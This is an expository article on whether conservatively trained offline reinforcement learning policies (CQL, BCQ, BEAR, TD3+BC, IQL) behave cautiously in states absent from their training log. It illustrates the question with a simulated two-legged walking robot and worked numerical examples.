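# Whether conservatively trained offline reinforcement learning policies act cautiously in unfamiliar states

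## Offline learning, dataset support and three meanings of caution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much numerical reward as possible. It usually learns by trial and error, acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning (called "batch" reinforcement learning in older papers), the program can't try actions out. It has to learn a good way of acting solely from a fixed record of past decisions, made by someone or something else, and their results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, gives health care as an example. Nobody would let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but the treatment histories of past patients already exist.

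The drawback is that the program cannot test actions that the record does not cover, so most methods discourage them. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this conservatism the dominant design principle of the field, and note that the classical formulation treats the result of training as a final decision rule, to be used unchanged. A program trained this way will not necessarily behave cautiously in unfamiliar situations.

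### A walking robot and its log

Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a manual page for a standard library of simulated test environments, describes a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. The robot's *state* is a list of 17 numbers, eight for position (the height and tilt of the torso and the angles of six joints) and nine for velocity. An *action* is a list of six torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. The robot takes a new action every 0.008 seconds for at most 1,000 steps, so a full run lasts eight seconds. The *reward* at each step is 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The run ends early if the torso sinks below a height of 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian, about 57 degrees.

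A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Here it would normally be a neural network that takes in 17 numbers and outputs six. It gives an output for any 17 numbers, including combinations that no walking robot has ever produced.

The *dataset* is the log. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) published *D4RL*, a collection of such logs for testing offline methods. To make their "medium" log for the walker, they trained a controller by ordinary trial and error, stopped while it was still mediocre, and recorded a million steps. Each entry holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in the log, which here is the mediocre controller and in a hospital's records would be the clinicians. Other logs in the collection come from untrained networks, from equal mixtures of expert and inferior controllers, and, for different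 tasks, from human demonstrators and hand-written controllers.

A robot repeating one gait passes through much the same postures over and over, even in a log of a million steps. The *dataset support* is the set of states, and of actions in those states, that the log covers with more than negligible density. For a single gait, it is a small fraction of the possible combinations of 17 state numbers and six torques. Fu and colleagues list such narrow data, which is typical of human demonstrations and hand-written controllers, among the properties that can make offline algorithms diverge.

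Most of the theory relies on *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the estimated total future reward of taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed log

Q-learning, the classic method for estimating these values, works through the log entry by entry. For an entry with state *s*, action *a*, reward *r* and next state *s′*, it moves the estimate Q(*s*, *a*) towards the target

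$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The value of a torque is the immediate reward it produces plus the value of the best action the robot could take next. The second value is itself an estimate, so the method bases estimates on other estimates, which is called bootstrapping.

The problem is that the maximum is taken over every possible action in *s′*, while the log records what happened after only one or a few of them. The network has to extrapolate values for the rest from its training data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*. Some extrapolated values are too low and some are too high, and the maximum selects the high ones.

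Choosing the highest estimate overstates the value even when the errors average out to zero. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives this from Jensen's inequality. Suppose ten torques in some state are all truly worth 100 points, and each estimate is independently 20 points too high or too low with equal chance. The largest estimate will be 120 in all but one case in 1,024. The overestimate grows as the errors become more spread out, and they are most spread out where data are scarce.

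The surplus then travels. Because Q(*s′*, *a′*) sits inside the target for Q(*s*, *a*), an inflated value at one step inflates the value of the step before. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put this as a recursion. Write ζₖ for the total error after *k* rounds of training and δₖ for the fresh error that round *k* adds. Then

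$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

Training never directly reduces δ at unfamiliar actions, because they never appear in the log as the action whose value is being estimated. In the example above, if the same 20 points enter at every update and γ is 0.99, the surplus grows to about 1,980 points for an action whose true value is 100.

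Ordinary trial and error corrects this overestimation. The robot tries the overrated torque, stumbles, and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimation can even be useful in that setting, because it leads the learner to collect data where it has little. A robot learning from a fixed log can't make this correction, and *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes the possible results as catastrophic, especially when the log is small.

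Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, using a standard algorithm that trains a policy network to maximise the Q-value. In the most telling of their three experiments, two learners ran the same algorithm on the same growing dataset, but only one chose the actions that generated the data. The other did much worse in every trial. Good data did not prevent the failure in another experiment, where the log came entirely from an expert. The learner soon drifted to actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it never learned the task.

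More data doesn't reliably help either. Kumar and colleagues trained a similar algorithm on expert logs of a simulated running robot. The true returns were negative, but the estimated Q-values were enormous and positive, and enlarging the log did not close the gap. Ordinary Q-learning on a log can sometimes work, though. Levine and colleagues describe a robot-grasping system that learned well this way from about 500,000 logged attempts, although it improved considerably once it could make new attempts.

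The repairs all interfere with that maximum. *SMAC* (2026) sorts most of them into methods that train the policy to produce actions close to the data, methods that keep the policy's own actions out of the target, and methods that use *pessimism*, meaning deliberately low estimates where data are thin. The best-known pessimistic method, Conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty that pushes down the Q-values of unfamiliar actions relative to logged ones. BCQ, from Fujimoto and colleagues, and BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, are *behaviour-constrained* methods, which keep the policy near the behaviour policy.

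"Near" can mean different things even here. Kumar and colleagues argue that matching the behaviour policy's probabilities is too strict, because if the log came from a controller that acted almost at random, a learner that matched it would too. BEAR is therefore designed to exclude only actions that the behaviour policy hardly ever took, and the learner can choose freely among the rest.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

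So far everything has concerned an odd torque in an ordinary posture. An odd posture is a different problem.

An *unfamiliar action* is one that the behaviour policy never or hardly ever took in a state that the log does contain. Ni and colleagues write the supported actions of a state *s* as the set of actions whose frequency in the data at *s* exceeds a small threshold ε:

$$\mathrm{supp}_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = \{a \mid \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{D}}(a \mid s) > \epsilon\}.$$

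A state that does not appear in the log has no supported actions. A rule that allows only supported actions therefore excludes every action in that state, so it cannot guide a policy that must still choose one.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), actions only at states in the dataset, because training only visits those states. The policy's actions in other states aren't used in any update, so they can't corrupt the estimates. Levine and colleagues similarly observe that a shift in actions corrupts the training targets, while a shift in states doesn't affect training and only does harm when the policy is in use.

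Researchers have probably paid much more attention to unfamiliar actions than to unfamiliar states because unfamiliar actions make value estimates explode visibly during training, while the training curves show no sign of problems with unfamiliar states.

For *unfamiliar states*, Mao and colleagues offer a formal definition. The problem exists when there is some state *s* for which

$$d^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}_T}(s) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad d_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = 0.$$

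The left-hand quantity is the density with which the learned policy π visits *s* in the test environment, and the right-hand quantity is the density of *s* in the dataset. The policy can reach *s*, but *s* never appears in the dataset.

The definition establishes that such a state exists, but not how often the policy reaches one or how much harm follows. For a robot with continuous readings, a strict comparison with the log would also make nearly every state unfamiliar, since two runs almost never agree on all 17 numbers to the last decimal. In practice, unfamiliarity is a matter of degree and depends on distance from the well-covered region. A torso tilted slightly further than in the log is a minor concern, but a tilt of 50 degrees is more serious if the log shows only upright walking, and the simulator would not yet count that robot as fallen.

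Mao and colleagues trace unfamiliar states to three origins:

- **Unfamiliar actions.** No constraint holds perfectly, and an untried torque can swing a leg into an untried posture.
- **Randomness.** The run may begin somewhere new, or a familiar action in a familiar state may happen to lead somewhere new. The simulated walker starts each run with random offsets of up to 0.005 in its positions and velocities, which is gentle compared with how a real machine might start.
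- **Outside disturbances.** Wind or a human shove can push the robot out of its usual range.

Conservative training targets unfamiliar actions. This can make the robot's own actions less likely to take it into unfamiliar states, and Levine and colleagues cite a bound that supports this. If the policy differs from the behaviour policy by at most ε in each state, measured by KL divergence (a statistical distance), the distribution of visited states differs by an amount of order ε/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 that multiplies ε by 10,000, and they call the bound very loose in practice. Even if its policy copied the log perfectly, the robot could still start in an unfamiliar position or get shoved.

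*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) likewise lists states outside the dataset's support as a separate challenge, which gets worse when an adversary adds noise to the states. Mao and colleagues expect "uncontrolled behavior" when a policy reaches such states, since it was not trained on them. Ni and colleagues say only that the policy may become brittle.

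### What "cautious" can mean

Part of the confusion is verbal. Papers use "cautious", "conservative" and "pessimistic" for properties that can come apart.

One meaning of caution is pessimism about the unknown. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study an idealised learner with unlimited computing power. It considers a set of possible models of the world and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. Enlarging the set makes the learner more pessimistic. Given an assumption about the models it considers, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with probability 1−δ, cause no unprecedented event. Practical offline methods are also pessimistic, but this strong guarantee about behaviour does not carry over to them, because they lower the value estimates for particular actions and do not search over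 all the worlds that the data allow.

Caution can also mean staying close to past behavior. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) uses "caution" for a penalty on the policy's long-run distribution of states and actions. In one example, the penalty measures how far that distribution departs from one learned from demonstrations. This is broader than the constraints in BCQ or BEAR because it covers the states the policy reaches as well as the actions it takes there. But the algorithm relies on a simulator that can generate the outcome of any action in any state, which an offline learner lacks. An offline learner can compare its actions with logged actions only in the states the log contains.

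Outside the technical literature, "cautious" usually means holding back, by slowing down, stopping or asking someone. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) begins with a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. A person would slow down, but current learning algorithms do not develop that instinct.

The simplest experiment shows that a program can learn good value estimates and still fail to act cautiously. The program sees images of handwritten digits and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 point if right and nothing if wrong. The eleventh is a request for help and always earns 0.25. After training, the program sees pictures of clothing. Asking for help is the obvious choice, yet a program that simply takes the action with the highest estimated reward does so less than 2% of the time. It passes over the safe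 option if even one of its ten extrapolated estimates for the digits is above 0.25.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues then built a program that does act cautiously. They trained many networks on the same digits from different random starting points. Given a picture of a boot, the networks predict different rewards for the ten digit actions, but they all predict 0.25 for asking for help. A policy chosen to do well under the worst of 20 sampled networks asked for help on 89% of the clothing images, when the program computed it separately for each image, and on 68% of letters. The remaining letters were mostly ones that look like digits, such as *o* and *s*. The policy still classified at least 96% of ordinary digits correctly. When the program computed one policy for all the clothing images together, that policy asked for help on only 29% of them.

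So pessimism can produce restraint, but the conditions were favourable. Asking for help was an available action from the start, and the training data determined its exact value. The program also computed its policy on the new images themselves, whereas a typical offline policy is frozen before it is used on anything new. Mohammedalamen and colleagues warn in a footnote against equating robustness to uncertainty with cautious behaviour, because whether one produces the other depends critically on how the program represents its uncertainty.

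The walking robot has none of those advantages. No setting of its six torques means "stop and get help", and setting them all to zero in mid-stride would make it fall over. If a shove leaves it leaning at 50 degrees, the most we could expect from the policy alone is a harmless action, such as a step that brings the torso back up or at least a soft descent. Conservative training lowered the policy's estimates for untried torques and kept its actions near the logged ones, but it did so in postures that the log contains. It is an open question whether either effect leads the policy to hold back, or at least to do no damage, in a posture outside the log.

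## How conservative training penalises unfamiliar actions

Offline training never computes an error for a posture that is missing from the log. Because the network uses the same weights for every posture, training still affects its output for the missing ones as a side effect. The main conservative methods penalise quite different things, but they all apply the penalty at states in the log.

### Conservative Q-learning

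Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), three of whom had also worked on BEAR, introduced CQL in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In the version they test most, training looks for the Q-function that minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

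Here 𝒟 is the log, π̂_β is the behaviour policy estimated from the log's action frequencies, and *y* is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The first term is the penalty, weighted by α, and the second is the Bellman error, the ordinary squared error between an estimate and its target. In the penalty, the log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so training shrinks it mostly by lowering the highest estimates. The subtracted part pushes up the estimates for logged actions. With continuous torques, the algorithm can't sum over every action, so it uses a sample.

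Both averages are over states drawn from 𝒟. Kumar and colleagues start with a penalty on an arbitrary distribution of states and actions, then restrict its states to those in the dataset because training never uses the values of unobserved states. They note that the policy may still meet such states at test time, which the penalty does not address.

The penalty works very well for the problem it targets. On the mediocre walker log, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm with no correction scored 0.9 and CQL scored 79.2, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. But these test runs start in nearly the same upright posture as the logged runs, and nobody pushes the robot during them.

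The theory behind CQL is a lower bound. Let V^π(*s*) be the true value of following policy π from state *s*, and V̂^π(*s*) the value that CQL's estimates imply. The amount by which π departs from the behaviour policy at *s* is

$$D(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Kumar and colleagues prove that V̂^π(*s*) ≤ V^π(*s*) for every *s* in the dataset, with probability at least 1−δ, if α is large enough. The size of α matters because the log is a finite sample. Rarely visited states have noisier estimates, and a larger α is needed to outweigh the noise. The proof comes with several other conditions:

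- The bound covers the average value over the policy's actions. Individual logged actions can still have estimates that are too high.
- The derivation assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action some probability at every logged state, so it leaves out actions that are strictly impossible under that policy.
- The basic version treats Q as a table with a separate entry for each state and action. An appendix extends it to linear models and, under a theoretical approximation, to neural networks.
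- When the policy changes during training, it has to change slowly. For this reason the practical algorithm gives the policy a lower learning rate than the Q-function.

*D* is the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard statistical distance. If we ignore sampling noise, the underestimation at a state depends only on *D* there and at the states that follow. The underestimation falls to zero when the two policies match, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. Suppose the log contains two actions in proportions 0.7 and 0.3, and the learned policy takes each half the time. Then *D* is 0.25/0.7 + 0.25/0.3 − 1, or about 0.19, whether the log contains ten visits to the state or ten thousand. So CQL's pessimism depends on how much the learned policy's choice of actions differs from the log's, not on how unfamiliar the state is.

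Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the CQL policy does at most a margin ζ worse than the behaviour policy. The margin includes a term that grows when the policy passes through thinly covered states. This term averages only over states the policy would visit in an artificial environment built from the logged transitions. The robot can't reach a posture in that environment that the log lacks, so the term doesn't protect against unfamiliar states.

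### One logged state with three actions

To illustrate the penalty, suppose a logged state has three possible actions with current estimates Q = (2, 1, 4). The behaviour policy took them with probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0), so the third action is unfamiliar, yet it has the highest estimate, which is how offline learning typically goes wrong.

The gradient of the penalty with respect to the three estimates is softmax(Q) − π̂_β. The softmax turns the estimates into probabilities in proportion to e^Q, here about (0.11, 0.04, 0.84). Subtracting the behaviour policy gives

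$$(-0.59,\ -0.26,\ +0.84).$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the first two estimates and lowers the third. With a step size of 1 and the Bellman error left out, the estimates become (2.59, 1.26, 3.16) after one step and (2.96, 1.47, 2.57) after two. After the second step, the first action, which is the most common in the log, has the highest estimate.

The three components of the gradient sum to zero because softmax(Q) and π̂_β are both probability distributions. The penalty therefore moved value from the unfamiliar action to the logged ones without changing the total, which is still 7 after two steps. This also follows from the loss, because adding 100 to all three estimates raises both the log-sum-exp and the average over logged actions by 100 and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

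This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns an average weighted by the policy. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to e^Q puts 84% of its weight on the third action. The first step lowers the average estimate from about 3.65 to 3.01 under those weights, but raises it from 1.7 to about 2.19 under the behaviour policy's weights.

In a real network, changing the estimates at one state also changes those at others. The Bellman error can also lower all of a state's estimates together if the values of the states that follow it drop. But the penalty itself only re-ranks actions within a state, and has no component that marks the whole state as bad.

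### Constraints on the policy

Behaviour-constrained methods act mainly on the policy and leave the Q-values closer to their ordinary form.

BCQ limits which actions the policy can choose. Fujimoto and colleagues train a generative network on logged pairs of states and actions, so that for a given state it proposes actions like those in the log. A second network can adjust each proposal by at most Φ, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. The method reduces to imitation of the log with a single proposal and Φ = 0, and to Q-learning with unlimited proposals and a Φ that spans the whole range of actions. The generative network learns typical actions only from logged states, but it proposes actions for any state.

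BCQ comes closer than the others to penalising states. It trains two Q-networks, and its target gives extra weight to the lower of their two estimates at the next state. If the networks value an action there at 10 and 6, and the lower estimate gets a weight of 0.75, the target uses 7, whereas a plain average would give 8. Fujimoto and colleagues intend this to steer the policy away from rare states, where the two networks tend to disagree. However, the next states all come from the log, so the adjustment can separate thinly covered states from well-covered ones but is never applied to states absent from the log. Their guarantee is similarly limited, because it requires the new run to start from a state in the log. Under that condition, an idealised version of BCQ matches or beats the behaviour policy if the environment is deterministic and the log consists of unbroken runs.

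In BEAR the limit is an explicit constraint. Kumar and colleagues, in the 2019 paper that introduced it, maximise the Q-value subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{MMD}\big(\mathcal{D}(s),\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=0.05.$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions using only samples from each, here a few logged actions and a few of the policy's. The constraint applies to the average distance across states, so it need not hold at every state, even within the log. A policy could match the log perfectly at 19 states out of 20, be at a distance of 1 at the twentieth, and still pass. An accompanying error bound contains a factor for how much more often the permitted policies visit any state than the log does, and this factor can be infinite if they visit states outside the log. Kumar and colleagues did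 not develop methods that constrain the distribution of states directly, leaving them for future work.

The simplest of the constrained methods is TD3+BC. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took a standard algorithm called TD3 and changed one line, so that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big].$$

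The first term of the TD3+BC objective, λQ, favours high-value actions, and the second penalises the squared distance from the logged action. If λQ rises by 0.4 for each extra unit of knee torque at some logged posture, setting the objective's derivative to zero shows that the policy will exceed the logged torque by 0.2 units. The penalty does not apply in an unlogged posture, because there is no logged action to measure the distance from. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls TD3+BC a "de-facto standard baseline", and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches it as one.

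### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) takes a different route. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the troublesome maximum by never looking up the value of an unlogged action during training. They add a network V(*s*) for the value of a state and train it together with Q on two losses:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_2^\tau\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\big],\qquad L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\big].$$

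The function L₂^τ is an asymmetric squared error that multiplies u² by τ when *u* is positive and by 1−τ when *u* is negative. At τ = 0.5, the V(*s*) that minimises this error is the average value of the logged actions. As τ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best logged action.

In the three-action example, the plain average is 1.7. V(*s*) is about 1.84 at τ = 0.7, which *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives as the typical setting, and about 1.95 at τ = 0.9. It can't exceed 2. The calculation never uses the third action's inflated value of 4, so that value doesn't need to be lowered.

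Kostrikov and colleagues obtain a policy by imitating the log, weighting each logged action in proportion to exp(η(Q − V)), where a larger η favours high-value actions more strongly. At η = 3, the policy in the example would take the first action about 98% of the time, compared with 70% in the log, and would never take the third. This method thoroughly solves the problem of unfamiliar actions. Every expectation, including the one for the policy, is an average over the log, and no term lowers any value. But training prepares an IQL policy no better than a TD3+BC policy for a posture outside the log.

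Ni and colleagues observe that conservative objectives rarely include explicit training on unfamiliar states. For the methods described here, this follows directly from the formulas.

### Why a low value does not make a policy hold back

One might hope for the pessimism to spread. A network trained to give low values to unfamiliar actions could, by generalisation, give low values to everything in an unfamiliar posture. Suppose that it does, and that the reduction is the same for all actions. This would still not make the robot careful, because for any amount *c*(*s*) that depends only on the state,

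$$\arg\max_a\big[Q(s,a)-c(s)\big]=\arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

Subtracting 100 from the action values (2, 1, 4) gives (−98, −99, −96). The third action still has the highest value, so a greedy policy still chooses it. A policy that samples actions in proportion to e^Q doesn't change either, because the common factor e^(−100) cancels. Both policies therefore act the same way whether the value estimates for a state are very low or very high, as long as the differences between them stay the same.

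A penalty can change which action a policy chooses only if it lowers the estimated value of some actions more than others. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does this at logged states by penalising other actions relative to the logged ones. An unlogged state has no logged actions to favour, so any unevenness in the penalty's effect there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and it could favour a gentle torque or a violent one.

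Low values would make a policy cautious if they didn't apply to one safe option, such as the request for help in the digit experiment, which had a fixed value. If the walker had a safe "stop" command with a reliable value of 0, the policy would choose it over an action valued at −96. A defer action, which hands the decision to a person, would also need a higher value than the alternatives to be chosen.

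A uniformly low value in an unfamiliar state also affects the policy's choice of action one step earlier. If a torque applied in a familiar posture leads into the penalised state, that torque's target drops by γ × 100, and the policy will tend to avoid it. Methods that penalise unfamiliar states use this effect. It can keep the robot from entering such states, but it doesn't help the policy choose a torque once a shove has put the robot in one.

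In *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue that, since only the order of the actions affects the choice, an unfamiliar action has to rank below the best supported one but needs no further penalty. Their idealised update assigns it the best supported value minus a small δ. In the three-action example, the 4 would drop to just under 2, even if the action's true value were −50. They report better scores than earlier methods on most of the simulated locomotion tasks they tried, especially with non-expert logs. This supports the view that much of the pessimism in methods such as CQL is unnecessary for choosing well among actions at logged states. It also means that a good offline policy can have Q-values that are useless as a warning signal. Like the other methods' losses, their extra loss uses states sampled from the log.

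### What the theory of pessimism guarantees

A stronger kind of pessimism subtracts a well-founded measure of uncertainty from the estimated value of every action in every state, whether logged or not. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses an algorithm of this kind for runs of *H* steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step *h*, it estimates every action's value from the log and subtracts an uncertainty Γ_h. It then raises negative results to zero, caps the rest at the number of steps remaining, and picks the action with the highest result. Γ has to be valid, meaning that with probability at least 1−ξ it is at least as large as the actual estimation error at every state, action and step.

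If Γ is valid in this sense, the policy's expected shortfall compared with the best possible policy π\*, often called its regret, obeys

$$V_1^{\pi^*}(x)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(x)\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\mid s_1=x\big],$$

where *x* is the starting state. The expectation follows the path of the best policy. Uncertainty about actions that the best policy would never take drops out, and this is what pessimism achieves. Without it, an action that the log contains only once, with a lucky reward, can top the ranking and mislead the learner. For a class of environments with linear structure, Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better.

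In a run of ten steps with Γ = 0.05 at each step, the bound on the loss is 1 point out of a possible 10, which is useful. If Γ is 5 at just two of the steps, the bound is at least 20, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 10 points.

The theorem does not require the log to cover all states or the learned policy to resemble the behaviour policy. For the linear case, its only assumption about how the log was generated is what Jin and colleagues call compliance, which means that the log's rewards and transitions must come from the same environment in which the policy will run. The guarantee does not carry over to a different environment, such as one where the robot has a heavier torso or the floor is slippery.

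Even in the same environment, the guarantee is of little use for a robot that is already in an unfamiliar posture. The theorem holds for every starting state, so we can treat the moment after a shove as a new start from an unlogged state *x*. But Γ is now large from the first step, and the bound is probably too loose to be informative. If the algorithm estimates the values of three actions in *x* as 2, 1 and 4, with an uncertainty of 5 on each, all three penalised values are negative and the algorithm raises them to zero. The actions then tie, and any of them counts as the best. So a pessimistic learner with a valid measure of its own uncertainty may still choose arbitrarily where it is most uncertain.

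The bound is also about average reward relative to the best policy, so it does not limit how badly a single run can go. Practical methods also rarely have a valid Γ. Kumar and colleagues observe in the CQL paper that offline methods based on estimated uncertainty have generally not performed well, because they need very accurate estimates.

Gaps in the log seem to matter even when nobody disturbs the robot. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy for ten episodes and compared its worst episode with its average. Policies trained by ordinary trial and error performed consistently. Every offline method they examined, including CQL and their own TD3+BC, produced policies that did reasonably well on average but much worse in some episodes. Random action choice is an unlikely cause, because a TD3+BC policy always gives the same action in the same state. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies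 generalise poorly to states missing from the log, though they did not test this directly.

Kumar and Singh (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning*, describe a plainer case, in which a robot that has learned to take an object out of an open drawer fails when the drawer starts closed. They fixed this by adding logs of other behaviour in the same setting and training with CQL on everything together, rather than by strengthening the penalty. Some of the added logs helped with the new starting positions, so the closed drawer was no longer an unfamiliar state. On a real robot, the resulting policy opened the drawer and took out the object in seven of eight trials, although no single logged run showed the whole task.

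## What a trained policy computes in a state it has never seen

A robot leaning at 50 degrees still gets six new torques at every step. The policy network multiplies the 17 state numbers by its weights, adds constants, applies a simple nonlinear function and repeats this layer by layer, as it does for an upright posture. If the log contains no such lean, the torques depend on the network's architecture and the weights it learned from other postures.

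### How networks extrapolate

Many policy and value networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies a single linear formula in each. Training can create many small regions where there is data, so that the network approximates a curve. Beyond the data, the outermost regions extend forever, so the network keeps applying the formula it used at the edge of the data.

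In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks on the curve *y* = *x*² between −3 and 3. All three fitted the curve almost exactly in that range but gave different outputs outside it. A ReLU network continues at about the slope it had at the edge, which gives roughly 27 at *x* = 6, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELUs, a smooth variant of the ReLU, followed the curve better at first but gave only about 1,100 at *x* = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

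ReLU networks can extrapolate perfectly if the true relation has the right form. Rocha and colleagues give the example of the absolute value of *x*, which consists of two straight lines. A ReLU network whose training data covers the corner between them can be right at any distance from that data.

For the walking robot, suppose the log shows leans of up to 0.1 radians, and that in this range the network's raw output for one hip torque is 0.1 + 4 × lean. Policy networks often use the tanh function to squash the raw output into the allowed range. At a lean of 0.1 radians, the torque is then about 0.46. At 50 degrees, or 0.87 radians, the same formula gives a raw output of 3.6 and a torque above 0.99, almost the maximum of 1. We can't tell from the log whether that much torque would help a falling robot recover or throw it to the floor.

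More data from the same postures might not settle the question either. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, so no test on noisy samples from that range can tell them apart. But at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard mean and spread, can keep the output bounded even far from the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer anywhere in an idealised, infinitely wide network bounds its average output for every input. Without the layer, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit. In the paper's experiments with small networks, ordinary ones continued the trend at the edge of the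 data, while normalised ones soon levelled off. On proteins larger than any in the training data, normalised networks explained about 50% of the variance in the target, compared with 31% for a plain network. Ziomek and colleagues stress that a bounded output need not be correct. A bound adds little for a policy that already limits its torques to between −1 and 1, since full torque in the wrong direction is within that range.

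*Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that, in scientific applications, trained networks often generalise much further beyond their data than pessimistic guarantees imply. For offline policies, *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) gives a rough idea of the size of the error. It uses two methods to train policies on mediocre logs of a simulated running robot, then compares their actions with an expert's in the expert's own states, most of which lie outside those logs. The mean squared errors were 0.458 and 0.462, or a typical error of about 0.7 on torques that range from −1 to 1. Part of this error is not due to unfamiliarity, because a policy trained on mediocre data is unlikely to match an expert even in familiar postures.

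### Why the output carries no warning

A wrong torque would matter less if the policy's output indicated that it was a guess, but the simplest policies can't do this. A TD3+BC policy is deterministic and outputs only six torques, so the output doesn't show whether they were extrapolated from distant postures.

Other policies output a probability distribution over actions, often a Gaussian with a mean and a spread for each torque. One might read a wide spread as doubt. But the network computes the spread from the same weights as the mean, and training fits both only at logged states. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write out the objective for the policy in SAC-N, a method that trains several Q-networks and uses the lowest of their estimates:

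$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\min_i Q_i(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The second term rewards randomness, and its weight α is unrelated to the α in CQL. Both terms are averages over states in the log 𝒟. Nothing in the objective rewards a wider spread of actions in an unlogged posture, so the spread there is also extrapolated.

Even when the spread of a policy's actions is well trained, it reflects how much the actions in the training data varied, rather than how uncertain the policy is. If a robot learned from demonstrations that pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, its actions would vary widely even though both routes are fine. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore concludes that the variance of a policy's actions is, by itself, a poor measure of its uncertainty.

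When there are only a few possible actions, a policy can turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. These probabilities can become extreme without evidence from the data. Suppose that beyond the edge of the data two actions have Q-values of 2 + *t* and 2.5 + 0.5*t*, where *t* is the distance from the edge. At *t* = 1 the values are equal and each action gets 50%. At *t* = 11 the first action gets 99.3%, and at *t* = 21 it gets more than 99.99%. Its probability rises only because its Q-value increases faster with distance.

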